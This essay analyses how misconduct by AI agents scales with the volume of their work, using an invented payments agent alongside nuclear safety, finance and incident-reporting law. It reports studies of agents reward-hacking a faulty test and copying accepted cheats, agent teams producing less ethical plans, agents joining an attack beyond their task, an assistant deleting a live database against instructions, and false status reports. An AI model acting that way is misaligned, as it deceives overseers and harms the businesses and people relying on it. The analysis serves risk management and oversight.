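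GAO also pointed out that a rate target can be misleading. Of the 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997, 12 killed one person each on the ground, mostly workers near the gate or ramp. Preventing those 12 would have cut the fatal accident rate by 14% but the number of deaths by less than 1%.

### Letting the total grow while the benefit exceeds the harm

An employer can also allow more incidents as long as the additional work does more good than harm. She keeps adding payments while

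benefit of the next payment > AI rate × harm per incident.

Suppose each act of misconduct costs $100,000. At one act per 4 million payments, the expected harm is 2.5 cents per payment. The first 500,000 payments are worth $5 each, because the company couldn't operate without them. The next 4.5 million are worth 10 cents each, and the last 5 million, which only get suppliers paid a few days sooner, are worth 1 cent each.

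All 10 million payments together bring $3 million of benefit and $250,000 of harm, but the last 5 million bring $50,000 of benefit and $125,000 of harm. The employer should therefore stop at 5 million. She would then have 1.25 acts of misconduct a year, which is more than total parity allows but far fewer than per-action parity allows.

Legal scholars distinguish between the *level of care* people take in an activity and the *level of activity*, or how much of it they do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, includes this distinction among its basic terms. Per-action parity concerns only care. Weighing benefit against harm limits both, and it works for new tasks because it doesn't require a human rate or total for comparison.

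Higher volume also makes more precautions worth their cost. Suppose a monitor costs $100,000 a year and halves the agent's misconduct. At 500,000 payments a year, it would prevent only about $6,000 of losses, so the employer would be right not to buy it. At 10 million payments, it would prevent $125,000, so it would be worth buying. The employer should therefore require a lower rate of misconduct per payment at the higher volume, even if she rejects total parity.

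The comparison is weak because the company that profits from the extra work will usually estimate the benefit. It also ignores who gains and who loses. If the company gains $3 million and two small suppliers lose $100,000 each, the net benefit is positive even if the losses bankrupt both suppliers. Making the company compensate them would help a lot, and would give it a reason to stop before the extra work does more harm than good.

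However, compensation can't repair every harm. If we simply add up the benefits, a trivial convenience with enough users could outweigh somebody's death. For example, if ten million people each save a minute, and we value a minute at 50 cents, the total is $5 million.

### An absolute cap on severe acts

For harms that nobody can undo, an employer could set a limit per year that stays the same regardless of volume. If she allows C incidents a year and the agent takes N actions,

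allowed AI rate = C ÷ N.

Suppose she will accept at most one fraud per century that is large enough to bankrupt the company. That is one per 50 million payments at 500,000 payments a year, and one per billion at 10 million a year. By the rule of three, she would need 300 years of clean payments at the new volume to show that the agent complies. A trial can't establish this, so she has to make such a fraud impossible or nearly so, for example by having the bank refuse any payment above $1 million unless two people approve it. The approval requirement protects the people a severe fraud would ruin, but some of the burden falls on everyone whose legitimate large payment has to wait.

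Nuclear regulators have debated whether limits like this should apply to each reactor or to all of them together. The NRC has used a goal of no more than one core damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For a large release of radioactive material, it considered a guideline of less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a reactor's operation. Because these limits are per reactor, a site with eight reactors that each just met the core damage goal would have an accident every 1,250 years on average.

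The NRC also has health objectives for the risk of death among people living near a plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005) argued that this should include the risk from every reactor on the site, since those people are exposed to all of them.

Its members disagreed about a proposed plant with eight small reactor modules. Some wanted a limit of one core damage accident per 100,000 years to cover all eight modules together, which would limit each module to about one per 800,000 years. Others wanted to apply the limit to each module separately, partly because a small module may contain too little radioactive material for a large release.

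*On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011) describes an option NRC staff considered, which would have divided the core damage goal for existing plants among the modules. This would have ignored that an accident in a small reactor does less damage than one in a large reactor. The same mistake is possible with payments. If k is 20 only because the agent splits each payment into 20 smaller ones, each false payment costs a twentieth as much, so a count of incidents overstates the increase in harm by a factor of 20.

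The committee also thought that a site whose risk already exceeded the health objectives should not get new reactors, though the old ones could keep running. Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, dissented. They objected that their colleagues would accept any number of old plants on a site, but would not accept a single old plant with a new, safer one beside it. They also worried that very strict limits would block reactors that were much safer than existing ones but still didn't meet the limits.

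A cap that applies only to AI could backfire in the same way. If clerks across an industry commit ten ruinous frauds a year and AI agents would commit two, a cap of one would keep the clerks in their jobs, and the ten frauds a year would continue. The cap therefore makes most sense for harm that AI adds, or for acts that the employer can cheaply prevent altogether.

Even a limit for a whole site doesn't limit the national total, because more sites can be built. The committee cited an estimate that all US nuclear plants together would cause about one early death and 90 later ones a year. This was tiny beside the roughly 600,000 deaths a year from accidents and cancer, but some members still wanted an explicit measure of the risk to society as a whole. A cap on an agent's misbehavior at each company wouldn't limit the total either, since a thousand companies could each stay below it.

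Simply adding up the risks can also be misleading. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, combined the risks at a site with two reactors and warn that a simple sum overlooks causes that can affect both reactors, such as an earthquake.

The employer can use different rules for different acts. Per-action parity is a reasonable minimum for the invoices her clerks used to pay, and she can judge new payments by weighing benefit against harm. Caps are probably best kept for the few acts that could ruin the company or a supplier. The clerks' old misconduct total is still useful as a warning level. If the agent passes it, she should check whether the extra work is worth the extra misconduct, but she needn't assume it isn't.

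### When one company answers for every incident

High volume also concentrates responsibility. At the 2025 death rate, about 35,000 people a year die on US roads. If one company's driverless cars did half of all driving, at half the human death rate, deaths would fall to about 26,000 a year, but the company would have to answer for about 8,800 of them. When people did that driving, the deaths were spread over thousands of drivers, few of whom were involved in more than one. Even if the company's cars were a hundred times safer than people, it would have to answer for about 180 deaths a year.

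The company would face thousands of lawsuits, while the 8,800 people a year who survived because of its cars would never know the cars had saved them. It might well withdraw the cars, and deaths would return to 35,000. This is a good reason to expect that a large operator will need to be much safer than people to stay in business, but a weaker reason to require that by law. The cars reduce total harm, and a victim is no worse off because the company was involved in other crashes.

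Concentration does justify a stronger duty to investigate and fix problems. Thousands of separate drivers can't easily learn from each other's crashes, and most will never have another fatal one. The company can compare all 8,800, look for common causes and change every car. A fix that prevented 1% of them would save 88 lives a year. It would be reasonable to judge the company on both its death rate and how quickly it finds and makes such fixes.

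The vendor of an office agent may be better placed than the employer to see a pattern of misconduct. If one vendor supplied a thousand companies with agents like the one in our example, each company would see two or three acts of misconduct a year, but the agents would commit 2,500 in total. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. An employer with two cases can't tell whether they are isolated, but a vendor that received reports from all its customers might be able to.

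### How incident rules treat accumulation

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents mostly treat each incident separately. To examine this, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve international attention and tried them on ten cases in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. Its thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that caused a thousand separate losses of $2 million each would do $2 billion in damage without any one loss coming near the threshold. The EU's AI Act refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", but gives no working method for detecting a pattern of incidents.

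The EU takes a different approach in finance, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause when checking them against its thresholds. These include effects on more than 100,000 clients and losses above €100,000. Suppose a bank's agent paid four false invoices of €30,000 each because of the same flaw. No single payment would reach the financial threshold, but the combined loss of €120,000 would exceed it.

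This DORA rule wouldn't catch an increase that comes purely from volume. If the bank's agent made 20 times as many payments and committed 20 times as many unrelated acts of misconduct, the rule wouldn't combine those acts, because they would have no common cause.

Some harms have no clear individual incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was generating about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour at the peak. They suggest a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but millions of them would rate 4 or 5. They also cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Presumably many of these people would have had the same problems without ChatGPT, so the figure isn't a count of harm caused by AI.

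For such cases, Gomez and colleagues propose a method from finance, where firms compare their fraud losses with a baseline and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. They argue that, since some harm is always present, the trigger should be an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution. This seems sensible, but an alarm based only on the share of users affected could miss a large rise in their number. If ChatGPT's user base doubled and the share with risk factors stayed at 0.07%, the number of people with risk factors would rise by half a million without triggering the alarm. A regulator therefore probably needs a tolerance for the total as well as the share.

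### AI usage and recorded incidents

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI incidents are growing faster or more slowly than AI use. They built an index of incidents from public reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. They built a second index, for usage, from the number of users, messages and units of text processed, and from companies' spending on AI models.

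From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%:

0.196 × 19.3 ≈ 3.8.

This calculation has the same form as the one for the payments agent, with the AI of 2023 in place of the clerks. The rate of recorded incidents per unit of use fell to about a fifth of what it had been, but the number of incidents still almost quadrupled. To keep the number steady, the rate would have had to fall by about 95%.

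The finding that the ratio fell between 2023 and 2025 is fairly robust. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after leaving out one or two data sources at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. When they left out only one source, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

They acknowledge that the size of the fall is much less certain. They have only three yearly data points, some of the 2023 figures are missing, and the incident index counts both harm that happened and harm that companies prevented. Journalists may also report a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the rate appear to fall even if it stayed the same. Usage is also hard to measure. Newer models can process far more text to produce a slightly better answer, so part of the growth in text processed may not reflect more work.

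The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so moderation figures per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection could explain part of the rise in moderation. Still, this comparison covers one company's product, whereas the main index compares worldwide lawsuits and news reports with several companies' usage.

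None of these figures is an actual rate of incidents or a comparison with people. They cover mostly consumer use, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about failures in their own offices, where agents do the work that employees used to do. The index also gives every incident the same weight, although Trout and colleagues think the worst ones are becoming more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025.

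## Shared faults and rare severe cases

At 10 million payments a year, the employer's agent commits an average of 2.5 acts of misconduct. Another agent with the same average could be far more dangerous to her if its misconduct comes all at once instead of one case at a time.

If the cases are independent, so that one false payment makes the next no more likely, about 8% of years will have none (e^−2.5), most will have between one and four, and a year with ten or more will happen about once in 3,600 years. Now suppose that another agent has a single hidden flaw. Each year there is a 1 in 40 chance that something, such as a new invoice format, triggers the flaw and the agent makes 100 false payments. The average is again 2.5 a year, but about 39 years in 40 will have no false payments and the rest will have 100 each.

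At $100,000 per false payment, both agents cost the company $250,000 a year on average. If the company has $2 million in reserve, it can survive twenty false payments in a year, and the agent with independent cases will practically never make that many. The flawed agent's bad year would cost $10 million. A supplier who might lose money to a false payment is equally likely to lose it under either agent, so the difference matters mainly to whoever covers the total, such as the company or its insurer.

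A clean record is also much weaker evidence about the flawed agent. An agent with 2.5 independent cases a year has about a 1 in 3 million chance of six clean years of payments, while the flawed agent has an 86% chance. The rule of three would treat those six years as demonstrating total parity, but it assumes that payments are independent, and here they aren't. The employer would need about 118 clean years to rule out a flaw that strikes one year in 40.

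### How a small correlation takes over

The spread of the yearly count depends on how strongly the outcomes of different actions are correlated:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

N is the number of actions and p is the chance that any one of them is misbehavior, so the average number of misbehaviors is Np. The correlation between two actions, ρ, is 0 if misbehavior in one makes misbehavior in the other no more or less likely, and 1 if both always turn out the same way. The formula for the variance adds p(1 − p) for each action and ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different actions. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the count's typical distance from the average.

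With 10 million payments and a 1 in 4 million chance of misconduct in each, the number of cases has a standard deviation of 1.6 if they are independent. For the flawed agent it is 15.6, even though the correlation between any two of its payments is only about 1 in 100,000, too weak to notice by comparing pairs of payments. Each payment is correlated with nearly 10 million others, so the expression in square brackets comes to about 97. At the clerks' old volume of 500,000 payments, the same ρ would give about 6.

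More volume normally makes a total easier to predict. If the number of independent payments grows a hundredfold, the average number of false payments also grows a hundredfold, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold. If the payments instead have a fixed positive correlation, the standard deviation eventually grows as fast as the average, so an insurer can't make the risk manageable by covering more customers.

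*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the failures of agents built on the same underlying model as almost perfectly correlated, so a bank would have to add up their possible losses with no discount for pooling. This assumption is far too strong for single payments, since a ρ of 1 would mean that in any year either all 10 million payments are false or none are. It is more plausible for copies that meet the same trigger. If one copy mishandles the new invoice format, the other nine probably will too.

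### One fault behind many failures

Engineers call many failures that arise from one shared fault a *common-cause failure*. The nuclear industry led the study of such failures from the 1970s because they can disable a backup along with the main system, as when two pumps break for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause from the "coupling factor", the shared feature that exposes several items to it. Their examples include shared software, procedures and staff.

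The simplest model is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits an item's failure rate λ into two parts,

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ,

where β is the share of failures that come from a common cause and therefore hit every item in the group. Suppose the employer has a second agent check the first one's payments, and each misses 1 forged invoice in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss 1 in a million. If β is 5%, both miss about 1 in 20,000, almost all of it from the common cause. A third copy as an additional checker would hardly help, because the model assumes that a common cause defeats all three.

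Engineers estimate β from data, expert judgment or checklists. One widely used checklist gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and valves, depending on how well designers have separated them. Two copies of the same language model are probably much more alike than two sensors are. But for two people on the same crew, Kelly and Boring's formula is roughly equivalent to a β of 50%.

Assuming that everything fails together is often too pessimistic. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, use a model that assigns separate probabilities to two items failing, three items failing, and so on. In the US nuclear data they present, only about one in six common-cause events from 1997 to 2020 was a complete failure of the whole group. Common-cause events also fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues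 don't explain the fall, but they point out that it leaves analysts with less and less data from which to estimate the risk. An employer whose agents rarely fail will have the same problem.

Using different models for different copies should reduce the danger. Suppose the employer divides her payments among ten unrelated models, each with a 1 in 40 chance per year of a flaw that causes ten false payments. The average is still 2.5 false payments a year, and the chance of a bad year rises from 2.5% to 22%. But a typical bad year now has ten false payments, which the company can survive, instead of 100. The standard deviation falls from 15.6 to 4.9.

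Models from different companies may be related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave to questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions, although nobody has publicly described any connection between them. That pair was unusual, but agreement on errors was substantial overall, and greater among more accurate models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

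Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors in the question-answering data, but a shared provider did not predict the relevant correlation in the market study. Buying from several vendors may therefore help with some tasks but do little for others.

Two strong models can be safer together than two weak ones even if they share a larger proportion of their errors. Suppose two weak models each get 10% of cases wrong and share half of those errors, so both are wrong in 5% of cases. If two strong models each get 2% wrong and share 80% of those errors, both are wrong in only 1.6%.

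People who work separately also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote independent versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, apparently because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failure. People and AI therefore differ only in how much they share faults, though the difference is large when a single model does the work of a whole industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it.

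### Agents that copy each other

Copies of a model can share a fault without any contact, but agents that work in teams can also pass misbehavior to each other. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six models. He fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. He told them not to tailor code to the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

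Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

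Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent cheated, so how far cheating spreads must depend heavily on the task.

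Cheating also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and the 94% figure comes from that model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, his results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

An agent can behave differently in a team even if nobody has deliberately added a cheating agent. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. The researchers work at Anthropic, the nonprofit Constellation Institute and MATS, an AI safety research program. Ten tasks asked for business advice, and two asked for software, such as a system to decide which hospital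 patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, a less ethical solution could better achieve the business goal.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Infobae describes a task in which a bank wanted larger profits from new loans. The single agent rejected targeting the most profitable customers as predatory lending and proposed financial health programs instead. It scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business on scales from 0 to 1. The team designed a campaign aimed at low-income areas and scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

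Single agents refused such tasks more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics on the business-advice tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals lower. Shen and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that dividing the work was partly to blame. Agents asked only for financial projections tended not to consider the customers, and other agents ignored those who raised concerns and then left them off later emails. The tasks had a built-in conflict between profit and ethics, so the results don't give a misconduct rate for ordinary work. But they mean that an employer who tests one agent and multiplies its misconduct rate by the size of the team may get the wrong total.

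METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, studied a real attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae, more than 90% of the 533 active agents took part once they had a way to, although they knew it was outside their task. If the agents had decided independently, many more would almost certainly have refused, unless each was already very likely to join.

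### Misconduct in human work groups

Human misconduct clusters too. After regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont from the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms, and their new coworkers soon began committing similar frauds. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) gives this example and examines whether dishonest colleagues cause misconduct or dishonest people end up at the same firms.

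Dimmock and colleagues studied 483 mergers of US financial advisory firms. For example, two merging firms might each have branches in Boston and Chicago, with a history of fraud only among the first firm's Boston advisers. After the merger, the second firm's Boston advisers work beside them, while its Chicago advisers get honest new colleagues. If the second firm's Boston advisers then commit more fraud than its Chicago advisers, firm-wide policies can't be the reason. The study found that advisers became more likely to commit fraud when their new coworkers had a history of it. The effect was stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, and advisers from the larger branch influenced those from the smaller one more than the reverse.

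Evidence on whether misconduct spreads among police officers is mixed. In London, a 10% rise in earlier misconduct among an officer's peers raised that officer's own later misconduct by 8%, but researchers in Dallas found no clear evidence that misconduct spread.

A common cause can also lead human staff to misbehave, even though they are not copies of one another. At Wells Fargo, a large US bank, aggressive sales targets pressured thousands of employees into opening millions of accounts that customers may not have asked for. The targets acted much like a bad instruction given to every copy of an agent. It would therefore be unfair to compare clustered misconduct by AI with a human staff assumed to misbehave independently. The fifty clerks' combined average of half an act a year might come from isolated thefts, or from a 1 in 20 chance each year that a dishonest supervisor draws several clerks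 into a total of ten thefts.

Agents even respond to some of the same pressures as people. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 210 office tasks while varying how the supervisor behaved, what the other agents encouraged and what the agent's memory contained. Each kind of bad influence made all six models behave worse, much as research on human workplaces would predict. The rate of unauthorized disclosures rose from 16.5% with no bad influence to 60.1% with two, but was 50.3% with all three, so the influences don't simply add up.

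Still, it usually takes longer to corrupt a human staff. A dishonest supervisor has to win over clerks one by one, and any of them may refuse or report him. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's collection. Copies of one model may vary much less than human clerks do, which can help as well as hurt. If an employer's model is as steady as Claude Opus 5.5 was in Vaid's tests, the whole team of agents refuses.

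### Correcting every copy at once

The best reply in AI's favor is that an employer can fix a shared fault once for all copies. If she finds and corrects the flaw behind a false payment, every copy of the agent improves, whereas dismissing one of 50 clerks for dishonesty doesn't make the other 49 more honest.

This can turn clustering into an advantage. Suppose the flawed agent makes its 100 false payments gradually over the year, and the employer's checks catch each one with a probability of a quarter. On average, the first one she catches will be the fourth. If she then stops all copies immediately and repairs the flaw, a bad year has about 4 false payments instead of 100, and the yearly average falls from 2.5 to 0.1, a fifth of the clerks' average. When cases are independent, catching one doesn't prevent the next unless it leads her to improve her controls.

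The advantage disappears if the harm happens faster than she can respond. A clerk makes about 200 payments in a working week, but the ten copies of the agent make about 190,000 in seven days. If all 100 false payments go out in one night, fixing the fault prevents a repeat but doesn't prevent any of that year's false payments. An employer who relies on correction needs to measure how long it takes her to notice a fault, find its cause and stop the agent. A monthly audit may have been enough for the clerks but is probably too slow for the agent.

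Results from newer models suggest that developers can correct such behavior, though not reliably. When Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent, the ethical gap between teams and single agents fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business-advice tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On a third task, recommending news articles, teams and single agents both became more ethical but the gap stayed at 0.14, so a fix that works on one kind of task has to be tested on others. OpenAI's GPT models showed little or no gap to begin with.

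Vaid's results suggest that the timing of a correction matters too. With a warning from an honest teammate, the cheating rate was 20% when the record didn't label the earlier cheat as accepted or rejected, but 82% when the cheat had already been accepted. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Removing the accepted cheat from the record as well would presumably be safer, though he didn't test this.

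People seem harder to influence for the better. *Team Building and Teamwork*, by researchers who studied financial advisers, says that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones. An employer can give every copy of an AI agent a new instruction overnight, but she can't change her staff's habits that quickly.

A bad update can also introduce a fault into every copy at once, as can a change to shared instructions or tools. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends that banks keep a record of these shared parts and have someone independent review each change. The employer could also give an update to one copy first and compare its payments with those of the other nine. But she may not control the timing. Trout and colleagues note that when a vendor withdraws a popular model, the risks for many businesses can change at the same time.

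### When incidents differ in severity

Every act of misconduct in the payments example costs the same, but real counts mix trivial incidents with ruinous ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite one failure in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A plain count would give this the same weight as a false report that a small task is finished.

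Suppose an employer is choosing between two coding agents that each carry out 100,000 tasks a year. A false status report costs $50 in wasted time and a deleted database costs $500,000. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False status reports per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Deleted databases per year | 0 | 0.5 |
| All incidents per year | 1,000 | 100.5 |
| Expected harm per year | $50,000 | $255,000 |

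Agent B has a tenth of the incidents but does five times the harm. The last row comes from multiplying, for each kind of incident,

expected harm = rate × severity × volume,

and adding up the results. For agent B's deletions, this is 1 in 200,000 tasks × $500,000 × 100,000 tasks, or $250,000.

Severity weights help only if they are realistic. Rabanser and colleagues weight a high-severity violation four times as heavily as a low-severity one. If deletions count as high severity and false reports as low, agent A scores 250 and agent B scores 25.5, so B still looks about ten times better. Such a coarse scale may be good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but in this example a deletion costs 10,000 times as much as a false report. An employer should use her own cost estimates where she can and apply the same ones to her staff. She should also allow for false reports that lead to something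 worse, such as when a manager releases software because an agent falsely reported that the software had passed its tests.

Multiplying rate by severity also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the individual harms, which may not be true of the hundred false payments. The company can absorb one loss of $100,000 a year for a century, but a hundred in the same year would bankrupt it, and its employees and suppliers would lose money too. The employer can account for this by estimating the harm of whole years instead of single incidents. A year with 100 false payments might cost $10 million in direct losses and another $30 million from the bankruptcy. If the chance of such a year is 1 in 40, the expected harm is $1 million a year, four times the figure she gets by treating each payment separately.

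Weighing expected harm against expected benefit doesn't work well when a single event would be intolerable. Suppose an agent brings in $1 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of destroying a company worth $50 million. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the agent looks worth using. But it has a 39% chance of destroying the company within 50 years, and no later profits could make up for that loss. A shareholder who owns a small part of many companies might accept that risk, but someone whose job or pension depends on this company probably wouldn't.

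The estimate is also least reliable for the worst events. If the employer thinks the annual chance is 1 in 10,000 and it is really 1 in 100, her figure for expected harm is a hundred times too low, and no trial would be long enough to reveal the mistake. She can't get the true chance from human records either, because few companies have had such a disaster.

For such events, an absolute cap is a better safeguard than an estimate of expected harm. The employer can also make the event less severe. If agent B's databases have backups that she has tested, a deletion might cost $5,000 instead of $500,000, and B's expected harm falls to $7,500 a year, well below A's. The backups have to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or the same mistake could delete them too.
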